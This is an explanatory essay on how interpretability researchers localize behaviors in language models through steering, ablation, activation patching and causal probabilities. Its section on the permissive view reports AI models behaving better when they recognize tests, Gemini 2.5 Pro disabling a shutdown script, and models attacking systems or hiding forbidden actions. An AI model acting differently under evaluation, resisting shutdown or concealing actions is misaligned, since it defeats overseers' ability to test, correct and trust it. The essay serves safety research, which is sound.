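# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as criteria for localizing behaviors in neural networks

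## What it means to say where a behavior is located

Localization is the search for the part of a neural network that produces a particular behavior. Researchers have reported that a small set of neurons makes a multilingual language model write in Chinese, and that adding one fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state makes it refuse requests. Developers use such findings to choose which part of a model to monitor, adjust or remove.

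The findings are easy to overstate. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the wording of 186 claims about the internals of models, drawn from 50 papers, with the evidence for each. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. This figure reflects how many claims could be misread more than how many were wrong, because the study assigned a fixed strength to verbs such as "encodes", which some authors use out of habit. The word "located" is similarly loose and can stand for at least five different claims. Telling them apart requires some background on how a language model computes and what it means for one thing to cause another.

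### From text to output

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the transformer, the design behind most current models, does this. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each input token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head calculates how much weight to give every earlier token, then copies a transformed version of those tokens' vectors to the current position. The feed-forward block passes each position's vector separately through a large set of neurons, units that each produce a single number. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector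 into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. If *x* is the vector entering a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps:

*x*(middle) = *x* + attention(*x*)

*x*(next layer) = *x*(middle) + feed-forward(*x*(middle))

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The last layer's output is the starting vector plus everything that every head and feed-forward block added. A late block can therefore use what a much earlier one contributed. Two blocks far apart can also add much the same information, so the model has two sources for it.

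A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights are fixed after training. A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a direction in activation space.

Directions need a word of explanation, since neurons look like the obvious units. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a small case that shows how this can happen. A toy network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and stores them in two neurons after rotating the pair by 20 degrees. Each neuron now holds a mixture:

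neuron 1 = 0.94 × (input 1) + 0.34 × (input 2)

neuron 2 = −0.34 × (input 1) + 0.94 × (input 2)

Changing either neuron disturbs the record of both inputs. Yet no information is lost, and the combination 0.94 × (neuron 1) − 0.34 × (neuron 2) gives back the first input exactly. That combination is a direction, and the network stores its first input along it rather than in either neuron. In a real model nobody knows the rotation in advance, and Geiger and colleagues leave open whether straight directions will always be the right units.

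Geiger and colleagues use "behavior" for the entire function from inputs to outputs. Researchers who work on localization usually mean something narrower, a pattern that they can describe in words and score across many inputs. Refusal is one example, because a researcher can count how often a model declines to help with a prompt and how often it complies.

### What counts as a cause

Most of this research relies, openly or not, on the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose reading predicts storms because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle by hand does not cause a storm.

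The word "alone" is needed because an intervention can change an outcome by a route that bypasses the variable it targets. Suppose a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover because they expect to. Giving the drug changed the outcome, but not through the drug's chemistry. Woodward's definition excludes such cases by requiring four things of an intervention on X. It must take over X completely, must not reach Y by any route that avoids X, must not come from something that also affects Y by another route, and must leave Y's other causes as they were.

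Overwriting one activation in a running network comes close to this ideal. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's smallest variables exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy. Concepts are harder to isolate, because even if researchers change only the activations they intend to, those activations may carry both refusal and tone of voice. A change meant for one then also alters the other, and the output may shift for the wrong reason.

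Structural causal models put the account into mathematical form. Such a model has a set of variables and an equation for each that determines its value from the values of its direct causes. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, writes this operation as do(*x*) to distinguish it from observing that the variable has the value *x*. A trained network is itself a structural causal model, with its activations as the variables and its arithmetic as the equations.

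An example with three variables shows how intervening differs from observing. The variables are whether a request is harmful, a component's activation, and whether the model refuses. In one possible network, harmfulness sets the activation and the activation sets refusal. In another, harmfulness sets both directly, and nothing later in the network uses the activation. If harmfulness alone determines the activation and refusal, the activation predicts refusal perfectly in both networks, so observation can't distinguish them. Setting the activation during a harmful request to its value for a harmless one distinguishes them, because only the first network stops refusing.

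Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to refusal.

- Association: do these activations differ between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers? A yes shows that refusal is predictable from this layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal.
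- Intervention: if an experimenter sets the activations to a chosen value, does the model refuse more or less often? A yes shows that intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested. Other places might work as well, and a new kind of prompt might break the effect.
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, where a trick got the model to comply with a harmful request, would a different activation have made it refuse? A yes holds for that one run and does not by itself extend to other inputs.

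Pearl holds that controlled experiments cannot settle counterfactual questions, because nobody can observe how the patients who received a drug would have fared without it. But with a neural network, an experimenter can run the same prompt twice and change one activation the second time. Joshi and colleagues still consider counterfactual claims hard to establish, because the answer depends on what is held fixed. One of the open questions they list is when swapping activations in a transformer gives the true counterfactual.

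### Three ways to intervene

Ablation replaces a component's normal contribution with zero, an average, or its value on an unrelated input. If the behavior weakens, it depended on that component for the inputs tested. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which switching off neurons active mainly for Chinese caused a multilingual model to answer in English.

Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations to push the output toward a behavior. A common way to compute the vector is to average the activations over prompts that elicit the behavior, then subtract the average over prompts that elicit its opposite. A multiplier on the vector controls the strength of the steering.

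An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, uses two inputs, the base and the source. The experimenter runs the network on the base but sets one component to the value it has when the network runs on the source. The rest of the network then computes as usual.

A post by the Stanford AI Lab works through an interchange on a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and stores their sum in a particular hidden unit before adding the third. On the base input 1, 3, 5, the stored sum should be 4 and the output 9; on the source input 4, 5, 6, they should be 9 and 15. If the hypothesis is right, moving the unit's value from the source run into the base run should make the network output 9 + 5 = 14, which neither input produces by itself. Ablating the unit would probably also have made the output wrong, but that would not have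 shown what the unit stored. A single output of 14 is only partial evidence, because the hypothesis has to hold for every pair of inputs.

### Five claims behind one word

A report that a behavior is located in a component may mean any of the following.

1. An observer can read the behavior off the component: its activations predict whether the behavior will occur.
2. An experimenter can control the behavior through the component: pushing on it makes the behavior more or less frequent.
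3. The behavior depends on the component: without its normal contribution, the behavior would not have occurred.
4. The component carries the behavior as a variable: it holds the value, such as "refuse" or "comply", that later steps use to produce the output.
5. The behavior is located only there: no other part of the network does the same job.

Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the next. Reading a property from a model's activations is the easiest to establish and the least informative. As Zhang and colleagues warn, "Decodability is not causality". Joshi and colleagues cite two findings that support this. Classifiers trained on a model's activations can score well even on labels that researchers assigned at random, so a high score may partly reflect what the classifier memorized. Other researchers erased one property at a time from the activations of BERT, an early language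 model. How accurately a classifier could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it hurt BERT's word predictions.

Control does not establish dependence either. Intervening at one point can make a model refuse even if its ordinary refusals are produced elsewhere. Dependence alone is also too weak a criterion for locating a behavior. Ablating an entire early layer may well stop a model from refusing and from doing nearly everything else, so nobody would conclude that refusal is located in that layer.

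Ablation can also miss a component that produces the behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gene complex that produces a trait while a second complex lies inactive. Knocking out the first switches on the second, so the trait survives and the first looks irrelevant. A geneticist can reveal the first complex's role by holding the second inactive while varying the first. The example also shows how the fourth claim differs from the fifth, because a component can produce a behavior in normal operation even if another could take over. To show that a component is the only location, a researcher would have to specify the alternatives and rule them out.

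These distinctions matter when removing a behavior. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop deferring to users who are plainly wrong. If the developer knows only that deference can be read from some layer, deleting that signal may not change the behavior. A steering vector that pushes toward disagreement can counteract deference, but whatever produces the deference stays in the model and takes effect again once the vector is removed. Ablating a component on which deference depends should reduce it, at least for prompts like those tested, but may also damage other behaviors that share the component. Evidence that the component carries deference as a variable gives better grounds for expecting an edit to remove deference without such damage. Removal is complete only if nothing else in the network can produce the deference instead. Zhang and colleagues caution that retraining the wrong subset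 of a model can shift the behavior to other parts, and Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that stopped working when someone rephrased the prompt.

Researchers disagree about how much of this list a claim of localization has to establish, and they hold four views. On the most permissive view, a component counts as the location of a behavior if intervening on it reliably changes the behavior for the purpose at hand. A stricter view requires the component to be both necessary and sufficient, meaning that the behavior disappears without it and appears when an experimenter supplies it. The causal abstraction view requires the component to match a variable in a high-level causal model, which is a small, readable account of how the network produces the behavior. Interchange interventions on the component and the variable must have matching effects. The most sceptical view is that even such a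 match proves little without further assumptions, for instance about the forms in which a network may encode a variable.

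## The view that reliable control is enough

On the most permissive view, reliable control is enough to localize a behavior, and researchers usually get that control by steering. The localization claims this view can support depend on what goes into a steering vector and how often the vector works.

### Making and applying a steering vector

To make a steering vector for deference, a developer collects examples in which the model defers and examples in which it does not, often in pairs that share a question and differ only in the answer. The model processes each example while the developer records the residual stream at one layer and one position in the text. If *h* is the recorded vector, the steering vector *v* is:

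*v* = (mean of *h* with deference) − (mean of *h* without deference)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common. In a made-up residual stream with only two numbers, if the average is (3, 5) with deference and (1, 5) without it, then *v* = (2, 0). Whatever the second number stands for, it becomes 0 because it is the same in both averages.

On a new input, the developer adds a multiple of *v* at the same layer:

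*h* becomes *h* + α*v*

A positive α should produce more deference and a negative α less. With α = −1, the vector (3, 5) becomes (1, 5), which is the average without deference. With α = −4, it becomes (−5, 5), which may be far from anything the model computes on its own. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the developer can switch it off at any time. Adding deference where there was none tests sufficiency, which is formalized as the probability of sufficiency (PS).

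The formula doesn't specify the layer or α, so developers usually try several layers and values of α and keep the combination that works best. "Steering works at layer 14" may therefore mean only that layer 14 did best for one vector on one set of prompts. Neighboring layers may do nearly as well, since a vector added at one layer stays in the residual stream.

### The argument for a handle that works

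In 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behavior on its existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, called evaluation awareness, and misaligned behavior reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%.

This is the motivating example in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues published in December 2025. The vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into many separately readable features, did no better, despite the field's years of work on them. Lindsey's team had only a rough idea of what was going on inside the model, and Nanda and colleagues conclude that "partial understanding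 sufficed".

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why one team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses a task with a measurable result, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in a current model, and judges methods by how well they do on it. The post recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and building something more elaborate only when those fail.

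Nanda and colleagues write about research strategy and do not define localization, but their position suggests an argument for the permissive view. Practitioners look for the location of a behavior because they want to control it, and they can measure directly whether they have succeeded. If intervening on a component succeeds, it makes no practical difference whether the network ordinarily uses that component. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and their patients were no worse off.

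The claim that knowing more would make no practical difference is doubtful, because knowing more sometimes leads to better control. Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind the causal abstraction framework, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that causal abstraction has already improved the steering of language models. Nanda and colleagues also accept that undirected basic science may produce the largest breakthroughs, but they think too many researchers already prefer it.

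Knowing what a steering vector does, beyond whether it works, can also change how a practitioner interprets a success. The 8% figure is useful only if the vector removed the model's recognition of the test. If the vector also made the model more reckless, some of the misbehavior came from the steering. Google DeepMind's researchers call this a core difficulty of such work. One check is to add a random vector of the same length and see whether misbehavior rises just as much.

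Another case from the post shows that a behavior can be controlled without being located. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a simulated computer terminal. The instructions warned that the machine would shut down before the model had finished, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time. The new prompt controlled the behavior reliably, but it would be wrong to say that the resistance was located in the prompt. The pragmatic position is more convincing as a claim that practitioners often don't need to locate a behavior than as an account of what locating one means.

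Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift away from breaking whole networks into understandable parts and toward safety work that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. But some of that work needs more than reliable control. The team now investigates incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These investigations often need to establish what was driving the model when it acted, which a vector that would have prevented the attack does not explain.

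### When steering works and when it fails

The permissive view requires reliable control, but an average effect can be positive even when control is unreliable. Suppose a vector raises a model's deference score by 4 points on eight prompts and lowers it by 6 points on two. The average change is +2, which looks like a modest success, although the vector did the opposite of what the developer wanted on a fifth of the prompts.

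*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) reports that, for every behavior tested, the effect of steering varied greatly from input to input and was negative on some inputs. Part of the variation was unrelated to the behavior, because models were easier to steer toward answers in a certain position or toward certain tokens. In a multiple-choice test, a vector that seems to increase deference may partly be increasing the model's preference for option A.

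In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked why some behaviors are easier to steer than others. The experiments used Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, and 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's conduct and personality. Two properties of the training examples predicted how reliable steering would be.

One is agreement between the pairs. Each pair of examples gives its own difference vector *d*, and *v* is the average of these. Cosine similarity measures how closely a pair's difference points along the average:

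cos(*d*, *v*) = (*d* · *v*) / (length of *d* × length of *v*)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The more closely the pairs' directions matched, the more reliably their average steered the model. When the directions differ widely, the average may describe none of them well.

The other property is how well *v* separates training examples with the behavior from those without it. Projecting each example onto *v* gives one number, and steering worked better when the two groups' numbers were well apart. Braun suggests that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

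Both findings support the permissive view somewhat. A developer can calculate the two measures before steering and avoid behaviors for which a vector is likely to fail. The findings also indicate that successful steering has some connection with how the model represents the behavior. But the connection is a correlation across datasets, and two-choice questions put to one small model are very different from the realistic tests that Anthropic ran on Sonnet 4.5.

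Braun also made vectors for the same behaviors from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which also compares seven prompt types, reports that every type had a positive effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual examples. A developer who only needs to control the behavior can pick any of the seven, but a researcher who wants to call one of them "the deference direction" has to justify that choice. Critics of steering claims take this objection much further.

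Braun's review of earlier work notes that strong steering can degrade a model's text, and that steering vectors often generalize poorly to prompts that differ from those used to make them.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that the strength at which a steering vector is applied can change which behavior it controls. Under the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions, and moving further along a direction means more of the concept. Hewitt used gradient descent to search for vectors that violate this rule. One vector steered a model toward four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on which of four strengths was used. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered toward a different task, and their sum steered toward an unrelated third task.

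One objection is that nobody would come across such vectors without looking for them. Hewitt answers that vectors made by averaging are not clearly more natural, and that optimized vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. The experiments show that successful control at one strength is weak evidence about what a direction represents. In the four-task case, the direction and strength together control the behavior. The experiments do not show that ordinary steering vectors behave this strangely, and Hewitt allows that some directions may be truly linear. Hewitt's practical advice is still close to the pragmatists', which is to evaluate interventions rigorously and use what works.

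Vectors that steer a model well may also be easy to find. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, took them directly from single neurons. Each neuron in a feed-forward block has one fixed vector, and whenever the neuron is active it adds a multiple of that vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then steered with the neurons' fixed vectors. In open models this worked about as well as trained methods. Steering adds the neuron's vector whether or not the neuron is active, so its success shows how later layers respond to the vector, but not whether the neuron contributes to the behavior when the model isn't steered.

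### A direction that never varies

Steering a component can work on every input even if interchange interventions on it fail, as Geiger and colleagues point out. A successful interchange does give the experimenter control. If moving a component's value from a run where the model defers into a run where it doesn't makes the model defer, the experimenter can produce deference by setting the component to that value. But steering can also push activations to values that no input would produce. Geiger and colleagues give the extreme case of activations that have the same value on every possible input. An interchange there replaces the value with itself and changes nothing, while steering can set a new value and may change the output.

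In the two-number residual stream from earlier, let the first number be 3 when the model is going to defer and 1 when it is not, and let the second number always be 5. The later layers add the two numbers and produce deference if the total is above 7. The table shows what happens when an experimenter intervenes on each number.

| Intervention | Input that normally gives deference (3 + 5 = 8) | Input that normally does not (1 + 5 = 6) |
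|---|---|---|
| Interchange the first number with the other input | 1 + 5 = 6, no deference | 3 + 5 = 8, deference |
| Interchange the second number with the other input | 3 + 5 = 8, no change | 1 + 5 = 6, no change |
| Add 2 to the second number | 3 + 7 = 10, deference | 1 + 7 = 8, deference |
| Subtract 2 from the second number | 3 + 3 = 6, no deference | 1 + 3 = 4, no deference |

The first number makes the model defer to one user and contradict another. The second number cannot cause that difference, because it is the same in both cases. It is still a perfect location by the standard of control, since steering it turns deference on or off for every input.

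The constant still matters, and this can mislead an experimenter who uses ablation. Setting the second number to zero stops all deference, which suggests that deference depends on it. Setting it to its average changes nothing, because its average is 5. Zeroing shows that the later layers need a value near 5 to work normally. It doesn't show why the network defers in some cases and not others, just as oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and its neighbor did not.

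Whether a real steering vector resembles this lever depends partly on how it was made. A vector made by subtracting averages has no component along a direction that is constant across its training examples, because both averages have the same value there. In the example, *v* was (2, 0), so adding it does not change the second number. A vector found by gradient descent can have such a component. The later layers in the example respond equally to both numbers, so optimizing a vector to raise the total as quickly as possible would increase both.

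Averaging does not protect against a milder version of the problem. Suppose the second number varies between 4.9 and 5.1 and tends to be higher when the model defers. An interchange can change it by at most 0.2, which is never enough to push the total past 7, but adding a steering vector along it with a large α easily can.

The interpretation of a steering result depends partly on the size of α. An interchange along the direction of *v* moves the base to the source's position on that direction. Averaged over all pairs with a deferring source and a non-deferring base, this movement is exactly *v*. Steering with α = 1 thus shifts activations as far as the average interchange would, and steering with α = 10 shifts them ten times as far. If a vector works only at high multiples, the researcher has probably found a way to control the behavior that the network itself doesn't use. If it works at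 α = 1, the direction is a better candidate for something the network uses. But an average shift can have the right effect while the individual interchanges fail, and even successful interchanges along a single direction can mislead.

Geiger and colleagues' framework allows for steering. It pairs each intervention on the network with an intervention on the high-level model, and a researcher can pair "add α*v" with "set deference to yes". If the effects match, the high-level model correctly describes what adding α*v does, but this is a description of how to control the network's reasoning, not of how the network reasons.

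### When a lever is all that anyone needs

A defender of the permissive view can accept all of this and reply that many people only want to control a model's behavior. For some purposes, that is enough. If a developer wants to change what a model does while the steering is switched on, and can measure both the behavior and the side effects on inputs like those the model will receive, it doesn't matter whether the steered direction varies in normal operation. This applies to a company that wants its customer service model to be less deferential, provided that it keeps testing.

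The evaluation of Sonnet 4.5 fits this view only in part. Anthropic chose the prompts, and the steering had to work only for the duration of the tests. But the purpose was to learn how the model would behave if it did not recognize a test. The result shows this only if the steered model resembles a model that does not suspect it is being tested, which is a claim about what the vector changed inside the model.

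A part of a model that reliably controls a behavior can still be useless for monitoring or deleting that behavior. In the example, a monitor that read the second number would report 5 whether or not the model was about to defer. Fixing the second number at its usual value would not remove the behavior, and if 2 were subtracted from it, the first number would still differ between the two kinds of input.

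Relying on a control method also means relying on later models to respond to it as current ones do. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that they may not, and that researchers who use single vectors to suppress evaluation awareness should already be planning for failure. The argument is based on an analogy with people. Weak steering would resemble an intrusive thought, which most people notice and do not act on, and strong steering would resemble a delusion. No measurement backs this intuition about future systems, but it does point to a real weakness in evidence from control alone. A developer who knows only that a vector worked on the last model has little basis for predicting whether it will work on the next.

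## The view that the component must be both necessary and sufficient

Successful steering shows at most that a component is sufficient for a behavior, but the stricter view also requires the component to be necessary. Few components meet either condition on every prompt, so researchers need a way to express how often a component meets each one.

### Three probabilities

Judea Pearl defined three suitable measures in 1999. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), Tian and Pearl worked out how much one can learn about them from data. Let a component be on (*x*) or off (*x*′), and let the behavior occur (*y*) or not (*y*′).

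- The probability of necessity (PN) covers cases where the component was on and the behavior occurred. It is the share of them in which the behavior would not have occurred with the component off.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) covers cases where the component was off and the behavior did not occur. It is the share of them in which turning the component on would have produced the behavior.
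- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) covers all cases. It is the share in which the behavior would occur with the component on and would not occur with it off.

In symbols, with do(*x*) for forcing the component on and do(*x*′) for forcing it off:

PN = P(*y*′ under do(*x*′), given *x* and *y*)

PS = P(*y* under do(*x*), given *x*′ and *y*′)

PNS = P(*y* under do(*x*) and *y*′ under do(*x*′))

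The probability of necessity (PN) matters in a lawsuit over a toxic chemical, where the plaintiff was exposed and fell ill and the court wants to know whether the illness would have happened without the exposure. The probability of sufficiency (PS) matters to an official deciding whether a healthy population may be exposed. A chemical can have a high PN and a low PS, or the reverse.

Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*, sort cases into four types, which make PNS easier to picture. Applied to prompts, they are:

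- compliers, where the behavior occurs only with the component on
- always-takers, where it occurs either way
- never-takers, where it occurs neither way
- defiers, where it occurs only with the component off.

PNS is the share of compliers. If a complier's component happens to be on, the behavior occurs, and the prompt adds to PN. If the component happens to be off, the behavior is absent, and the prompt adds to PS. Every complier is in one of these two groups, so adding them up gives the identity that links the three measures:

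PNS = P(*x*, *y*) × PN + P(*x*′, *y*′) × PS

### Two directions of patching

In a network, ablating a component on prompts where the behavior occurs estimates PN, and inserting its contribution on prompts where the behavior is absent estimates PS. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) divides its tests the same way, but measures their effect on a classifier that reads the activations, not on the model's output. Definitions of necessity and sufficiency vary somewhat. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) marks each example as passing or failing each test and reports the share that pass both. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) counts a component as necessary if ablating it removes nearly all of the model's preference for the grammatical continuation.

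Interchange interventions can test both necessity and sufficiency with a single pair of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two tests that use a "clean" prompt that produces the behavior and a similar "corrupted" prompt that does not. Denoising uses the corrupted prompt as the base and the clean prompt as the source, and noising swaps them. The component is sufficient to restore the behavior if denoising brings it back, and necessary to maintain the behavior if noising removes it.

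Heimersheim and Nanda show that neither result implies the other, using an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

Noising either the head or the neuron prevents the completion, so both are necessary. Denoising the neuron restores "Prize", but denoising the head does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. The head is therefore necessary but not sufficient. When either of two components can produce the behavior alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

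In this example, the neuron's value from the clean run already reflects what the head did there, so restoring the neuron also restores the head's effect on it. This makes the neuron's success weaker evidence of its own contribution. The same applies to any late component, so tests of sufficiency tend to favor components near the output, whether or not those components did most of the computation.

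The results in both directions also depend on how the two prompts differ. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that deal with the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation identifies those that deal with the language. A component that prepares the model to name a place has much the same value in all three runs. Swapping that value changes little, so the component looks unnecessary even if the model could not answer without it.

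Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they silence part of an animal's brain. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, review experiments on the auditory cortex, including some in which animals had to tell rising tones from falling ones. Silencing the cortex impaired the animals severely when both tones swept through the same frequencies, but only mildly when the frequencies partly overlapped, since an animal could then go by the first or last frequency it heard. An estimate of the probability of necessity (PN) likewise depends on the prompts used, and easier prompts may lower it.

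### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher runs a model on 1,000 prompts and records whether a component is on and whether the behavior occurs. The researcher then ablates the component wherever it was on and the behavior occurred, and inserts its contribution wherever it was off and the behavior did not occur.

| | Behavior occurs | Behavior does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Component on (400 prompts) | 360, of which ablation stops 90 | 40 |
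| Component off (600 prompts) | 60 | 540, of which insertion produces the behavior in 486 |

The three measures follow directly:

PN = 90 / 360 = 0.25

PS = 486 / 540 = 0.90

PNS = 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.54 × 0.90 = 0.576

Suppose also that there are no defiers, which are prompts where the behavior occurs only when the component is off. The behavior then occurs on 360 + 60 + 486 = 906 of the 1,000 prompts when the component is forced on, and on 270 + 60 = 330 when it is forced off. The difference in rates is 0.906 − 0.33 = 0.576, which equals PNS, as Tian and Pearl prove it must when there are no defiers.

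On the permissive view, a component with this much control over the behavior is an excellent candidate for where the behavior is located. Yet three quarters of the occurrences that seemed to come from the component (270 of the 360 in which it was on) continue without it. A developer who ablated it to get rid of the behavior would lower the behavior's rate only from 0.42 to 0.33.

This is not visible from PNS alone. Of the 576 compliers, 486 are prompts on which the component was off, so the high PNS mostly reflects what the component could do if turned on. That may still matter, for instance if an unusual prompt could turn it on, but it does not explain why the behavior normally occurs. Researchers should therefore report PN and PS separately.

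Observation alone would have been even more misleading. The behavior occurs on 90% of prompts with the component on and on 10% of prompts with it off. Epidemiologists often calculate an excess risk ratio from such figures, here 1 − 0.10/0.90 = 0.89, and read it as the share of cases due to the cause. Tian and Pearl show that this ratio equals PN only if there are no defiers and nothing else links the cause to the outcome.

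The example violates the second condition. With the component forced off, the behavior still occurs 33% of the time, far above the 10% on prompts where it was already off. The prompts that turn the component on evidently also tend to produce the behavior by another route. Courts have often held a cause responsible if it at least doubles the risk. This component would easily meet that standard, since the behavior is nine times as common when the component is on, but the true PN is only 0.25.

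### What population rates leave open

Xie and Li (2026) explain in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* that the three probabilities depend on pairs of outcomes that no one can observe together. Even a perfect randomized drug trial gives only the recovery rate with the drug and the rate without it.

Tian and Pearl derived the tightest limits that such data allow. Their limits combine the two rates from an experiment with the frequencies of cause and effect when nobody intervenes. For PN and PS they are:

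(P(*y*) − P(*y* under do(*x*′))) / P(*x*, *y*) ≤ PN ≤ (P(*y*′ under do(*x*′)) − P(*x*′, *y*′)) / P(*x*, *y*)

(P(*y* under do(*x*)) − P(*y*)) / P(*x*′, *y*′) ≤ PS ≤ (P(*y* under do(*x*)) − P(*x*, *y*)) / P(*x*′, *y*′)

A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. In the worked example, PN lies between (0.42 − 0.33)/0.36 = 0.25 and (0.67 − 0.54)/0.36 = 0.36. PS lies between 0.90 and 1.

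Counting prompts shows where the gap for PN comes from. With the component forced off, the behavior occurs on 330 prompts. The component was already off on 60 of them, so the other 270 are among the 400 prompts on which it had been on. If ablation never starts the behavior, all 270 are among the 360 prompts on which the component was on and the behavior occurred, and ablation stopped the behavior on the other 90. If ablation instead started the behavior on all 40 prompts where the component was on and the behavior absent, only 230 of the original 360 occurrences remain, ablation stopped 130, and PN is 130/360 = 0.36. The overall rates are the same in both cases, but the researcher can tell them apart by rerunning each prompt and counting the 90 directly.

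For PNS, the two experimental rates alone give limits:

P(*y* under do(*x*)) − P(*y* under do(*x*′)) ≤ PNS ≤ the smaller of P(*y* under do(*x*)) and P(*y*′ under do(*x*′))

These put PNS between 0.576 and 0.67 in the example. The frequencies without intervention can narrow the range, though here they do not.

Li and Pearl describe an invented vaccine trial in which 53% of the people forced to take the vaccine stay healthy, compared with 48% of those forced to go without. From the trial alone, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.52. Adding data on people who chose for themselves narrows the range to between 0.33 and 0.41, and Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective.

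If the vaccine protects 33 to 41% of people, the same figures imply that it harms 28 to 36%, because the 5-point difference between the groups is the share it protects minus the share it harms. PNS leaves out this harm because it counts only the people who benefit. Steering vectors can also have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs, so a researcher should look for these defiers too. Rerunning every prompt is an easy way to find them.

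### Whether anyone can know that a component was necessary

Researchers disagree about how far this advantage goes. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims about language models, including claims of necessity, "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. In their view, patching experiments usually show only that changing a component shifts the output on average, while a claim of necessity also requires a model of what stays fixed. They still recommend testing in both the noising and denoising directions as a practical step toward closing the gap.

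Geiger and colleagues are far more optimistic. They leave probability out of their framework and argue that claims about a network's structure can meet the highest standard of experimental falsification because researchers have exact access to every activation.

For a single deterministic run, Geiger and colleagues have the better case. Joshi and colleagues express necessity as a formula, which holds on a given prompt if setting the component to zero changes the output. An experimenter can compute the output with and without this intervention. The prompt, the weights and everything the network computed before the intervention are the same in both runs, and later components respond to the change. The experimenter could also freeze some later components at their original values, as the geneticist did by holding the second gene complex inactive, which would answer a different question just as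 exactly.

An activation has no built-in "off" value, so researchers must choose a replacement value when they ablate a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and repeats its main experiments with averages in place of zeros. In the worked example, ablation stopped 90 of the 360 occurrences. A different replacement value might have stopped 40 or 200, and each count would accurately measure the effect of a slightly different intervention.

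An ablation can also fail to remove the information it targets. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, often along a single direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that removing this direction does not remove the property, since a new probe trained on the altered activations can still read it. If the behavior survives such an ablation, it may be because the information survived too. The paper concludes that the result cannot support a claim about necessity either way.

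When the experimenters erased the whole subspace that carried the property, they could not fit a linear probe that read it, and the models turned out to depend on the property. They advise training a new probe after every ablation before interpreting the result. Slonina and colleagues describe the same hazard in brains, where sparing part of the target area can preserve some of the behavior.

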